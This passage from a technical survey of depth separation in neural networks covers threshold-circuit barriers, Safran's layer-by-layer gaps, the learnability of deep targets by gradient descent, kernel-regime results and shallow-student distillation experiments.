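Vardi and Shamir proved in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* that functions of the input's length, such as Eldan and Shamir's thin shells, don't help either. Suppose the target and the input distribution depend only on the length, and a network with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial width approximates the target. Along any ray from the origin, this network has only polynomially many pieces, so under mild conditions on the inputs, the two-hidden-layer construction for Eldan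 and Shamir's target also works for this target.

One hidden layer is enough if the target is a sum of separate functions of each coordinate and the coordinates are independent. Showing a gap beyond two hidden layers therefore required a different kind of function.

### Threshold circuits

Complexity theorists had been stuck on a similar question for longer. A threshold circuit is a neural network whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose units, including the output unit, return 1 if a weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, given three inputs, one hidden unit can check whether at least one input is 1, a second whether at least two are, and a third whether all three are. If these units return u₁, u₂ and u₃, then u₁ − u₂ + u₃ is 1 when the number of 1s among the inputs is odd and 0 when it is even. A circuit of "depth 3" has two hidden layers, as in Safran's convention.

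The goal is to find, for each number of hidden layers, a function that needs exponentially fewer units with one more layer. For circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates, Sipser and Håstad showed in the 1980s that each extra layer greatly reduces the number of gates some functions need. For threshold circuits, the only such result is between one and two hidden layers, and it assumes that the weights of the shallower circuit are at most polynomially large. Threshold units can use much larger weights. For example, a single unit can check whether one n-digit binary number is at least as large as another by giving the digits the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n−1).

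Some of these questions are easier for networks with real-valued inputs. Eldan and Shamir's theorem holds with no limit on the weights, and Telgarsky's separates networks with a growing number of layers from those with a fixed number. Both corresponding statements about threshold circuits are still open.

### Natural proofs

In 1997 Razborov and Rudich explained why deeper circuits are hard to analyse. To prove that small circuits can't compute a function, one usually finds a property that the function has but that no function computed by small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich call such a proof natural if a noticeable share of all functions have the property and a program can check for it in time polynomial in the size of the truth table, which lists a function's outputs for all 2ⁿ inputs.

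Such a proof would conflict with cryptography. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a random function. Suppose small circuits of some kind can compute pseudorandom functions. A natural proof against these circuits uses a property that random functions often have and these pseudorandom functions never have. Checking for that property would distinguish the two. If pseudorandom functions exist, as most researchers believe, no natural proof can work against these circuits.

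Threshold circuits of polynomial size with three hidden layers can compute the leading candidates for pseudorandom functions. The barrier therefore applies to circuits with three or more hidden layers. The lower bounds may still be true, but most known techniques can't prove them.

### Vardi and Shamir's barrier

Vardi and Shamir showed that these difficulties also apply to ReLU networks. Suppose polynomial-width networks can approximate a function with h′ hidden layers but not with h, where h′ is fixed and h is at least 3. Then, under conditions described below, there is a function of 0/1 inputs that polynomial-size threshold circuits can compute with 3h′ + 3 hidden layers but not with h − 2.

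| Hidden layers in the shallower ReLU network | What an exponential gap would prove about threshold circuits | Does such a gap exist under these conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new | Yes, by Eldan and Shamir's theorem |
| 2 | Nothing new, as far as anyone knows | Open |
| 3 | One hidden layer, with any weights, is sometimes too few | Open |
| 4 | Two hidden layers are sometimes too few | Open |
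| 5 or more | Three or more are sometimes too few, which natural proofs can't show | Open |

The conditions are mild. Apart from rare exceptions, the target's values must be at most polynomially large, and the inputs must lie within a polynomial distance of the origin. Knowing all but one of an input's coordinates must not confine the remaining one to an extremely short interval. Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a ball satisfy these conditions.

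The proof turns the deep ReLU network into a threshold circuit with a converter at each end. The proof first rounds each input coordinate to a fine grid. Rounding could change the output a lot where the network is steep, but steep pieces cover little of the input space. Suppose the output stays between −1 and 1 and has 1,000 linear pieces along some line. A piece with a slope above a million is at most two millionths long, so all such pieces together cover at most 0.002 of length.

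On the grid, weights with polynomially many binary digits can reproduce the outputs almost exactly. Threshold units can then do the arithmetic in binary, and the final affine map converts the result back to an ordinary number. If a threshold circuit with only h − 2 hidden layers could replace the middle part, the whole network would approximate the target with h hidden layers, which contradicts the assumption that no such network can.

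### An exponential saving from every layer

Safran's theorem holds for every number of inputs d from 2 upwards and every h from 1 upwards. There are a function with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 1, and a distribution of inputs, such that

- some network with h + 1 hidden layers, of width at most a constant times d⁴, computes the function at every point
- every network with h hidden layers, of width at most 2ᵈ/(2dh), has a mean squared error of at least 1/24.

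The weights can be of any size. Always answering ½ gives an error of 1/12 on these inputs, so a narrow network with h hidden layers can at best halve that error.

The proof builds the function by repeated copying, starting with the tent 1 − |x₁| on the cube where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. A network with no hidden layers is an affine map, and the best affine approximation to the tent is the constant ½, with an error of 1/12.

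Each copying step adds one hidden layer. The original cube contains 2ᵈ tiny cubes, each near a point whose coordinates are all ½ or −½. The new layer enlarges each tiny cube to the size of the original, so the new function contains 2ᵈ full copies of the previous one. A layer in a sawtooth network folds its input in a similar way but makes only two copies. The construction starts with the tent, which uses one hidden layer, so the function uses h + 1 hidden layers after h steps.

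In a network with h hidden layers built to approximate this function, each first-layer unit switches on or off along one hyperplane. A single hyperplane could cut half of the tiny cubes if they sat exactly at the corners of a larger cube, so Safran shifts them slightly to ensure that no hyperplane meets more than d of them. A first layer of w units then cuts at most wd of the 2ᵈ cubes. With 20 inputs and 1,000 units, it cuts at most 20,000 of the 1,048,576 cubes, or less than 2%.

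Inside every uncut cube, each first-layer unit is either always on or always off, so the whole layer merges with the next affine map. What is left has h − 1 hidden layers and must approximate a copy of the previous function, so the same argument applies again. After h rounds, the error is at least

(1/12)(1 − wd/2ᵈ)ʰ.

If w is at most 2ᵈ/(2dh), the power is at least ½, which gives 1/24.

Most of the units in the deeper network compute the shifts. For each of about d³ randomly chosen groups of coordinates, 2d ReLUs compute whether the number of negative coordinates in the group is odd or even. Small multiples of these results then shift each tiny cube by its own amount. Tracking the constants in the proof gives a width of roughly 11d⁴.

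For 50 inputs, this means four hidden layers of about 70 million units are enough, whereas three hidden layers need more than 3.7 trillion units in at least one layer to get the error below 1/24. For 20 inputs, the theorem shows no advantage, because four layers use a width of about 1.9 million and the lower bound for three layers is only 8,738.

### Why the inputs are so far away

The shifts leave some groups of d + 1 cubes almost on a common hyperplane, so the cubes must be extremely small to ensure that no hyperplane meets every cube in such a group. Their width is 2 to a power of order −d³. For ten inputs, it is less than 2^(−1,000), far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating point can represent.

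Enlarging such small cubes makes the function extremely steep. Safran reduces the slope to 1 by stretching the inputs, which moves all of them to a distance of 2 to a power of order hd³. Vardi and Shamir's theorem doesn't apply because it requires nearly all inputs to lie within a polynomial distance. Safran can therefore prove an exponential gap at every depth without settling anything about threshold circuits.

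As with the earlier targets, rescaling only moves the exponential factor from the distance to the slope or the accuracy. Shrinking the inputs back into the unit cube also squeezes them into tiny cubes again, which violates Vardi and Shamir's condition on short intervals.

Nobody knows whether an exponential gap remains when slope, distance and accuracy are all moderate. Safran suggests starting by comparing three hidden layers with two, since a proof for that case would have no known consequences for threshold circuits.

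### An exact gap between three hidden layers and two

Safran's second theorem avoids the extreme scale by requiring exact equality instead of approximation. For every d from 3 upwards, it gives a function g with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 2√d. Three hidden layers, with widths of order d⁴, 2d and 1, compute g everywhere. Any network with two hidden layers that equals g on the cube where each coordinate lies between −1 and 1 needs at least

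2^(d−1)/d

units in its first hidden layer. For 50 inputs, this is about 11 trillion.

To compare scales, Safran multiplies the radius of the domain by the function's slope and divides by the range of its values. Rescaling does not change this number. It is at most 2d for g, but about 2ᵏ for the sawtooth Sₖ and 2 to a power of order d³ for the function that the first theorem uses to separate the same two depths.

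The construction starts with max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|), whose graph is a pyramid when d = 2. At 2^(d−1) points on the edge of the region where it is positive, its creases meet in the same way as those of max(0, x₁, x₂) at the origin. When d = 3, these points are (±½, ±½, 0). A network with one hidden layer can't produce this pattern, even in a tiny region around one of these points.

In a network with two hidden layers, a first-layer crease must therefore pass through each of these points. Otherwise, the first layer would merge with the next affine map near that point, leaving only one hidden layer to produce the pattern. For the original function, a single crease can pass through all the points, because their last coordinate is 0. The original function can be computed by two hidden layers with 2d + 1 units in total. To get g, Safran uses one more hidden layer to shift the points slightly,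 so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. The first layer of a network with two hidden layers then needs at least 2^(d−1)/d creases.

The theorem holds only for exact representation. The shift moves each coordinate by at most 1/(32d(d − 1)), so the original function differs from g by at most 1/(32(d − 1)) at any point. For 50 inputs, a network with two hidden layers and 101 units is within 0.00064 of g everywhere, although an exact match needs trillions of units.

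### How exponential gaps fit with exact conversion

Brunck and colleagues' theorem shows that some network with two hidden layers equals g at every input, and Safran's shows that every such network has an exponentially wide first layer. The two results are compatible because a network can exist and still have to be exponentially large. Safran noted before Brunck and colleagues' proof appeared that the gap would remain even if two hidden layers turned out to be enough for every piecewise linear function.

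The same reasoning applies to the functions in the first theorem. One that five hidden layers of polynomial width can compute also has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers. Adding two layers that only pass the output along turns this equivalent into a network with four hidden layers and, except in trivially narrow cases, the same width. The two-layer network must therefore be wider than 2ᵈ/(8d), and no conversion method can avoid this growth in general.

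Exact shallow equivalents can also require specially balanced weights. Safran cites a 2026 result by Grillo and Montúfar that deep networks with weights anywhere in certain ranges compute functions that no shallower network with generic weights can compute, whatever its width. Generic weights are those without special coincidences. Converting these deep networks to two hidden layers therefore requires such coincidences, for example weights that make unwanted creases cancel exactly.

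### Exact outputs from 0/1 inputs

The theorems so far use continuous inputs. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, proved a different kind of bound for n inputs that are each 0 or 1. Their function assigns a prime to each input, multiplies the primes whose inputs are 1, and takes the square root. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, for example, the input (1, 0, 1) gives √10.

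A deep network can build up this product one factor at a time. If a is the product so far, x the next input and p its prime, two ReLUs compute

max(0, a − Mx) and max(0, √p·a − M(1 − x)),

where M is a very large number. Their sum is a if x is 0 and √p·a if x is 1. This takes n hidden layers with at most n + 1 units each, including units that carry the unused inputs forward.

For a network with n inputs and h hidden layers of width w, where w is at least n, Krishnan and Mossel prove that w^(h+1) must be at least of order 2ⁿ. (They count the output as a layer, so they write the exponent as the depth.) Leaving constants aside, a network with 100 inputs needs a width of about 10 billion with two hidden layers, a million with four and 1,000 with nine. If the width is polynomial in n, the number of layers must grow at least as fast as n/log n. Like the sawtooth theorems, this result separates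 a growing number of layers from a fixed number, but it doesn't separate three layers from two.

The proof counts paths through the network. For a given input, the output is a sum over paths from the inputs and biases to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if it starts at a bias or an input equal to 1 and all its units are on, and zero otherwise. Every output is therefore the sum of some numbers from one fixed list, with one number per path. No combination of the 2ⁿ square roots with rational coefficients equals zero unless every coefficient is zero, so a list with fewer than 2ⁿ numbers can't produce them all. A network with h hidden layers has only about w^(h+1) paths.

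This argument requires exact outputs. Once the square roots are rounded to any finite number of digits, they become fractions and are no longer independent. Krishnan and Mossel point out that a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute the first N binary digits of the product by adding logarithms and then taking an exponential. The circuit's size is polynomial in n and N, so even an error of 2^(−n) doesn't require more layers as n grows.

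They also show that a similar theorem about yes-or-no outputs would be much harder to prove. When z is an integer, max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z) is 1 if z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so two ReLUs can replace any threshold unit with integer weights. If a yes-or-no function is too hard for ReLU networks with polynomial width and weights of polynomially many digits, it is therefore also too hard for polynomial-size threshold circuits of similar depth. If the number of layers those networks needed grew with n, no polynomial-size threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers could compute the function. Nobody has proved this for any explicit yes-or-no function.

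### Circuit results since October 2026

AI-written proofs have recently settled several old questions about other kinds of circuit. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys some of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. One of these manuscripts improved a decades-old bound for AND/OR circuits with two hidden layers. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) soon went further. For any fixed number h ≥ 2 of hidden layers, it gives functions that need AND/OR circuits of size 2 to a power of order (n log n)^(1/h), where the classical bound has n^(1/h). Threshold circuits are more powerful than AND/OR circuits. They can compute whether the number of 1s in the input is odd with one hidden layer of n units, while AND/OR circuits of any fixed depth need more than polynomial size.

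On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant with no minus signs, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound as exponential in (log n)^(4/3), which is far below exponential in n. The next day, OpenAI published a paper on matrix multiplication that also contains a superlinear lower bound for checking whether all items in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) extends this bound to circuits whose gates each have two inputs. None of these results separates threshold circuits of different depths.

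For threshold circuits, the known lower bounds are much weaker, except when there is one hidden layer and the weights are small.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Units that some known function needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomially large | Exponentially many |
| 1 | Any | About n^2.5 |
| 2 | Polynomially large | About n^1.5 |

The last row comes from *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (Kane and Williams, 2015). The second row comes from *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026), and its function belongs to E^NP, a class of very hard problems. For 100 inputs, n^2.5 is only 100,000. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR* (Nag, 2026) counts connections instead of units and gets a bound close to n³ for one hidden layer.

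In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) extended the n^1.5 bound to sigmoid units. It also showed that passing on graded values can save connections. To check whether the number of 1s is odd, one sigmoid unit can add up all n inputs and send the result to the second hidden layer, where each unit needs only one incoming connection. The total number of connections is proportional to n, which is fewer than threshold circuits with any fixed number of layers need.

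No one knows whether polynomial-size threshold circuits with some larger fixed number of layers can compute a function that polynomial-size circuits with one hidden layer and unrestricted weights can't. The same question is open for two hidden layers, even when their weights are at most polynomially large. Finding such a function for two hidden layers with these weights would also settle the question for one hidden layer with any weights, because one extra layer is enough to replace large weights with small ones while increasing the circuit's size only polynomially. The question is also open for three or more hidden layers, where a proof would have to get around the natural-proofs barrier.

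## Whether training can find the functions that need depth

The separation theorems use deep networks whose weights are set by hand. In practice, gradient descent has to find the weights from examples. Depth then helps only if a deep network of modest size can represent the target function, gradient descent finds such a network, and training a shallow network fails.

A separation theorem proves that some deep network approximates the target function well and that no shallow network of modest size does, so training a shallow network of that size must fail. The theorem doesn't show whether training the deep network works any better, and it doesn't cover shallow networks that fail in training even though good weights for them exist. Zhao adds that such a theorem doesn't show that real data have such a target, or that a limited number of examples is enough to identify it.

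### Fractals with coarse and fine detail

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies the task of deciding whether a point belongs to a fractal. The simplest case is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n rounds, 2ⁿ intervals of length 3^(−n) remain. Half of the examples come from these intervals and are labeled +1, and the other half come from the gaps and are labeled −1.

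A deep network can solve this task by folding, much as the sawtooth networks do. It repeatedly lays the two halves of the set on top of each other, so 2n hidden layers of 10 units each classify every example correctly. If the examples include the 2^(n−1) smallest gaps, the output must change sign twice at each gap. By the piece count used for the sawtooths, a network with one hidden layer then needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 units.

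How hard the task is for a smaller network depends on where the negative examples lie. If most are in the large gaps, a network that finds only those gaps is right most of the time, but if all are in the smallest gaps, a network that can't resolve them does no better than guessing.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that, in the second case, gradient descent can't start. The intervals that remain after n′ rounds, where n′ is less than n, have a total length of (2/3)^n′. If n′ is large enough, a network with random starting weights very probably has no bend inside any of them, and its output on each interval is then a straight line. Each interval contains equally many positive and negative examples, both arranged symmetrically about its centre, so a small change to any weight changes the average output equally for both labels. The benefit on one label cancels the harm on the other, which makes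 the gradient exactly zero, and the network misclassifies half of the examples.

The proof requires the target to have very fine detail. For networks of width 10 with just enough layers to represent the target, it guarantees this outcome with 99% probability only when n is at least 38. The intervals are then shorter than 10⁻¹⁸, which is too short for 64-bit arithmetic to resolve over most of the range.

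In practice, training also estimates the gradient from a sample, which means it isn't exactly zero. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that random steps on such a flat surface are very unlikely to reach a good solution, but their theorem covers only the exact gradient at the start of training. They prove a similar result for any Cantor distribution on which the error of shallower networks is exponentially close to ½, and conjecture that the pattern holds for all distributions.

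They also trained networks on four two-dimensional fractals with five levels of detail, using 50,000 examples each. The next table gives the best test accuracy over widths from 10 to 400. "Even" means the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, and "finest" is the most fine-grained of the six spreads they tried.

| Fractal | One hidden layer, even | Five hidden layers, even | Five hidden layers, finest |
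|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Cantor set in two dimensions | 74% | 99% | 78% |
| Pentaflake | 76% | 90% | 56% |
| Vicsek fractal | 68% | 86% | 59% |

Depth helped on all four fractals when the spread was even, but the finest spread removed much of the benefit on three of them. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that the Sierpinski triangle is an exception because it has only three copies per level, which makes the whole task fairly easy.

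The Cantor result is the clearest evidence that training, rather than network size, limited accuracy. A network with five hidden layers of 200 units reached 99% on the even spread. The smallest gaps supply a tenth of those examples, so the network must have classified most of that tenth correctly, and the same weights would score above 90% on any other spread. Yet a network of the same size trained on the finest spread reached only 71%.

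In the conference version of the paper, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz added a Vicsek fractal with six levels, on which networks with one to five hidden layers all scored only slightly above 50%. This result is harder to interpret because their construction needs 1,250 units per layer to represent that fractal with so few layers, and the networks they trained had at most about 200. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy rose gradually with depth and one hidden layer already did far better than chance, so the results on real images were more like those for the even spread.

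### What shallow networks must manage first

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved a more general version in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a cube and no network with two hidden layers, even a very wide one, does noticeably better than a constant guess. Then gradient descent on a deeper network does not noticeably improve on its starting point.

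The proof uses the fact that, at the start of training, the gradient for each weight depends on how strongly the target correlates with the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. With ordinary random weights, this derivative changes fairly slowly with the input, and a network with two hidden layers can approximate any function that does. If the target correlated noticeably with the derivative, such a network could therefore predict the target better than a constant guess. If no such network can, every gradient is tiny and the weights hardly move. When networks with two hidden layers improve on a constant guess by at most 1/α, the trained network's improvement after T steps is at most of order T²/α, multiplied by factors that depend on the network and the step size.

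Telgarsky's sawtooth, treated as a classification task, is an example. Its labels are +1 and −1 on alternate intervals of length 2^(−n). Contributions from neighbouring intervals almost cancel, so the average product of the labels with any function of slope at most 1 is at most 2^(−n−1). For n = 20, this is less than half a millionth. Gradient descent from standard starting weights therefore can't learn the sawtooth for large n, even in a network deep enough to represent it exactly. This obstacle is separate from the fragility of the sawtooth's weights.

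The theorem assumes exact gradients, smooth activations and a fixed number of inputs. Training on one example at a time can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm, so a proof that it fails would have to rely on unproved assumptions, such as those behind cryptography. Malach and colleagues also exclude the targets of Eldan and Shamir, Daniely, and Safran and Shamir, because one hidden layer seems able to approximate them slightly better than a constant does.

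A target may also be unlearnable even when a small shallow network can represent it. A parity function takes inputs that are each −1 or 1 and multiplies a hidden subset of them. One hidden layer of modest size can represent any parity function, but with 50 inputs there are about 10¹⁵ possible subsets. Any two parity functions are uncorrelated, so a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. As a result, no efficient algorithm that relies only on approximate averages over the data can learn them.

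Malach and colleagues prove the same for a family of functions that need two hidden layers. These functions check whether two lists of bits share an odd number of 1s within an unknown set of positions. Two hidden layers of polynomial size can represent each function. If the set is large, one hidden layer of polynomial size can't do noticeably better than chance, and training can't learn the function even when the network is deep enough to represent it.

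### A ball that gradient descent can learn

Malach and colleagues left open whether deeper networks can learn the targets that their theorem excludes. Safran and Lee (2021) proved in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* that deeper networks can learn one of these targets, the indicator of a ball. In their paper, the ball has a radius between 1 and 2.

Their network has a wide hidden layer of sigmoidal units, followed by a single unit that acts as a second hidden layer. This unit adds up the results and clips the total to between 0 and 1. The hidden weights stay at their random starting values, and gradient descent adjusts only the weights in the sum. The random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so suitable sums can approximate functions of the input's length. The sum only has to be at least 1 inside the ball and at most 0 outside, apart from a thin shell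 around the target's sudden jump, because clipping then makes the output exactly 1 or 0.

For a mean squared error of ε, the width r must be at least of order 1/ε⁵, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of inputs, d. Training then takes about r³ log² r examples and r log(r/ε) steps. These counts are polynomial but enormous, because the theorem also requires r to be at least 12,000⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, which implies more than 10⁵² examples. Safran and Lee did not try to reduce the constants.

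Without the clipping, the network has one hidden layer in the ordinary sense. Safran and Lee prove two lower bounds for such networks:

- With a heavy-tailed input distribution, no training method can bring the error below order 1/d⁴ unless the network is exponentially wide.
- When each input is the sum of two random points on the unit sphere, gradient descent with small enough steps needs exponential time to reach an error of order 1/d². For a fixed error, their bound is only a power of d.

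Together with the positive result, these bounds establish all three claims for this target at high accuracy. But training never changes the hidden layer here, so the advantage comes from one extra nonlinearity at the output. Ordinary training also adjusts the hidden layers, and the usual explanation for deep networks' success is that each layer learns features the next can build on.

### Hierarchies that leave clues

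Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, analysed a task in which the layers do build on one another. The inputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the number of inputs, d, is a power of two. With eight inputs, one of their "deep quadratic functions" is

(½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)/√2 + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈)/√3.

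Each level multiplies pairs of products from the level below, and all levels contribute equally to the function's mean square. The learner isn't given the pairings of inputs or products.

Each layer of the learner forms every product of up to two values, taken from the original inputs and the products that the previous layer kept. It then fits one weight at a time by gradient descent on the squared error, and sets small weights to zero. The product x₁x₂ keeps a nonzero weight because it appears in the target and so correlates with it, while x₁x₃ doesn't appear and its weight becomes zero. The next layer can then form x₁x₂x₃x₄ by multiplying two surviving products. With 64 inputs, each layer has to test only 8,129 products, although 2⁶⁴ exist.

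For a fixed accuracy and d inputs, the theorem's guarantee requires about d¹⁰ examples per layer and d² gradient steps per weight, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 64 inputs, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 5 × 10²² examples per layer and 4 million steps per weight, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. That is more examples than there are possible combinations of input values, so the guarantee is informative only for larger d.

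Unlike ordinary training, the procedure trains the layers one after another with fresh examples for each, uses units that multiply their inputs, and removes small weights. The trained network can then be converted into a more standard one with log₂ d + 3 hidden layers, but Ren and colleagues leave training all the layers together as an open problem.

For the other half of the separation, they prove that certain networks with a fixed number of hidden layers have a root-mean-square error of at least ¼ when d is large enough, compared with 1 for always answering 0. A polynomial of fairly low degree can approximate these networks closely, but it contains no products of √d or more inputs, and such products account for at least a third of the target's mean square.

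The networks in this lower bound have polynomial width, smooth activations and tightly limited weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the weight matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most about d^(1/512), which reaches 2 only when d is 2⁵¹².

Without such a limit, one hidden layer would be enough. The product of k inputs that are each −1 or 1 depends only on their sum, which has k + 1 possible values, so k ReLUs can compute the product. Computing and adding up all the products in a deep quadratic function of d inputs takes d log₂ d ReLUs in a single hidden layer, which is 384 for 64 inputs. The theorem therefore separates deep from shallow networks only when the weights are small. It doesn't determine whether ordinary training would find these 384 units.

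*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies a hierarchy that resembles a grammar. The label is a single symbol. Each symbol has m possible replacements, each a string of s symbols. Replacing every symbol in this way for L rounds turns the label into the input, a string of s^L symbols. A convolutional network with L layers, trained one layer at a time, can learn to recover the label using about m^L examples and polynomially many gradient steps.

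Earlier researchers conjectured that a shallow network needs about m to the power s^L examples, but this remains unproven. With s = 2, m = 4 and L = 5, the deep network's figure is 1,024 and the shallow network's is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The deep network in the theorem also has an advantage, because its architecture already groups the symbols in the same way as the grammar.

In both hierarchies, the lower levels correlate with the final answer, so a layer can learn something useful before the later layers have learned anything. This fits the earlier negative results. With 64 inputs, the pairs alone account for a sixth of a deep quadratic function's mean square, so even a shallow network can partly approximate it. A parity function on a hidden subset of inputs has no simpler parts that correlate with the answer.

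Ordinary training of a deep network can also pass close to shallow solutions. In *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained networks with three, four and five hidden layers to classify irises from a few measurements, and all three stalled at almost the same error levels. To explain this, they take a shallow network at a point where its gradient is zero and insert an extra layer whose units stay on for every training example, so that the layer acts as an affine map and can be merged away. The deeper network then gives the same outputs on the training data, and its gradient is also zero. However, the deeper network can leave some points where the shallow one would be stuck, because the extra layer adds directions in which the error falls.

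### When the hidden layers barely move

In one well-studied setting, depth brings almost no advantage. If a network is extremely wide and starts from suitably scaled random weights, gradient descent can fit the training data while changing each weight very slightly. The output is then almost exactly its starting value plus the sum of each weight change times the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. These derivatives stay fixed throughout training, so learning amounts to fitting a linear model with the derivatives as its features.

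Such a model is a kernel method. It predicts the output for a new input from that input's similarity to each training example, as measured by a fixed function called the kernel. Here the function is the neural tangent kernel, which multiplies the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight at the two inputs and sums these products over all weights. Its formula depends on the number of layers.

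*Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) compares these kernels for fully connected ReLU networks whose inputs lie on a sphere. Any function on the sphere is a sum of components with frequencies k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the kernel has a strength for each frequency. The faster the strengths fall as k grows, the smoother a function must be for the kernel method to represent it. For the neural tangent kernel, the strengths fall as k^(−d), whatever the depth. Deep and shallow kernels can therefore represent essentially the same functions, and their measures of how hard a function is to fit differ by at most a constant factor.

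A simpler kernel, for networks that train only the output weights, shows why depth matters so little. For one hidden layer, the similarity of two inputs depends on the cosine u of the angle between them:

κ(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π.

Each further hidden layer applies κ again. For nearly identical inputs, with u = 1 − t and t small, κ is approximately 1 − t + 0.3t^(3/2). Applying κ twice gives approximately 1 − t + 0.6t^(3/2). This doubles the coefficient of the last term but doesn't change the exponent 3/2, which determines how fast the strengths fall.

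This result doesn't extend to networks that learn features. A kernel is fixed before training, so it can't favour the features relevant to a particular target. The kernels that Bietti and Bach studied depend only on the angle between inputs, so on inputs of −1 and 1 they give every product of eight inputs the same strength. With 64 inputs there are about 4.4 billion such products, and a deep quadratic function uses eight of them. The layered learner finds those eight because its earlier layers have already picked out the right pairs and groups of four. Bietti and Bach present their theorem as showing a limitation of using kernels to explain depth.

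Learning features can matter even without extra depth. Malach and colleagues cite a proof by Yehudai and Shamir that kernel methods, including the neural tangent kernel, can't efficiently approximate a single ReLU unit. But gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer can learn such a unit.

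## How much depth trained networks use

Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks use the depth they have. One method is to train a shallow network to imitate a deep one. Another is to remove or rearrange the layers of a deep network and measure what it can still do. Both methods compare performance on particular data, which is a much weaker test than whether two networks give the same output for every input.

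### Shallow students of deep teachers

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained a deep network (the teacher) on labelled examples, then trained a shallow one (the student) to reproduce the teacher's output scores. They used the raw scores because converting them to probabilities makes the differences between unlikely answers tiny. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 become probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995, so a student trained on the probabilities could ignore the first two.

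The main test was TIMIT, a set of recorded sentences in which the network has to identify the speech sounds. The convolutional networks in the table also use max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch.

| Network | Trained on | Hidden layers | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Labels | 1 | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Shallow, very wide | Labels | 1 | 180 million | 23.6% |
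| Deep | Labels | 3 | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Deep, convolutional | Labels | 4 | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Nine convolutional networks, averaged | Labels | 4 each | 125 million | 18.5% |
| Shallow student | Scores of the nine | 1 | 12 million | 21.6% |
| Shallow student, very wide | Scores of the nine | 1 | 180 million | 20.0% |

The small student did slightly better than a network of the same size with three hidden layers trained on the labels. One hidden layer could therefore represent a better function than training on the labels had found. The wide student came close to the single convolutional network but had about 14 times as many parameters. The count was that low only because the student had an extra layer of 250 linear units, added to speed up training. Merging that layer into the next one would leave the outputs unchanged but raise the number of weights to about 800 million.

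On CIFAR-10 photographs, networks without convolution did badly at any depth, so Ba and Caruana put a convolutional layer and max-pooling before the student's 30,000 ReLUs. The student therefore had at least two hidden layers. With about 70 million parameters, it misclassified 14.2% of the test images, compared with 11.0% for the four averaged networks it imitated.

Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) answered the question in their title, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, with "Yes, they do." They pointed out that the earlier image student was about 30 times larger than a single teacher network, which had 2.1 million parameters. (Ba and Caruana's draft lists about 35,000 for the teacher, too few for its last hidden layer alone.) The earlier teachers were also well below the best accuracy of the time.

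Urban and colleagues averaged 16 networks, each with eight convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers, to get a teacher with 93.8% accuracy. They trained students of fixed sizes and used an automatic search to choose the layer widths and training settings. Each convolutional student also had one fully connected hidden layer.

| Student | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
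|---|---|---|---|
| No convolution, 1 hidden layer | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| No convolution, 2 hidden layers | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| No convolution, 5 hidden layers | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

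The largest gap is between students with and without convolution, and it is due more to shared weights than to depth. A convolutional layer with 128 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, applied to a 32-by-32 colour image, has 3,456 weights. The same affine map written as an ordinary matrix has about 400 million entries, far more than would fit in any of these students.

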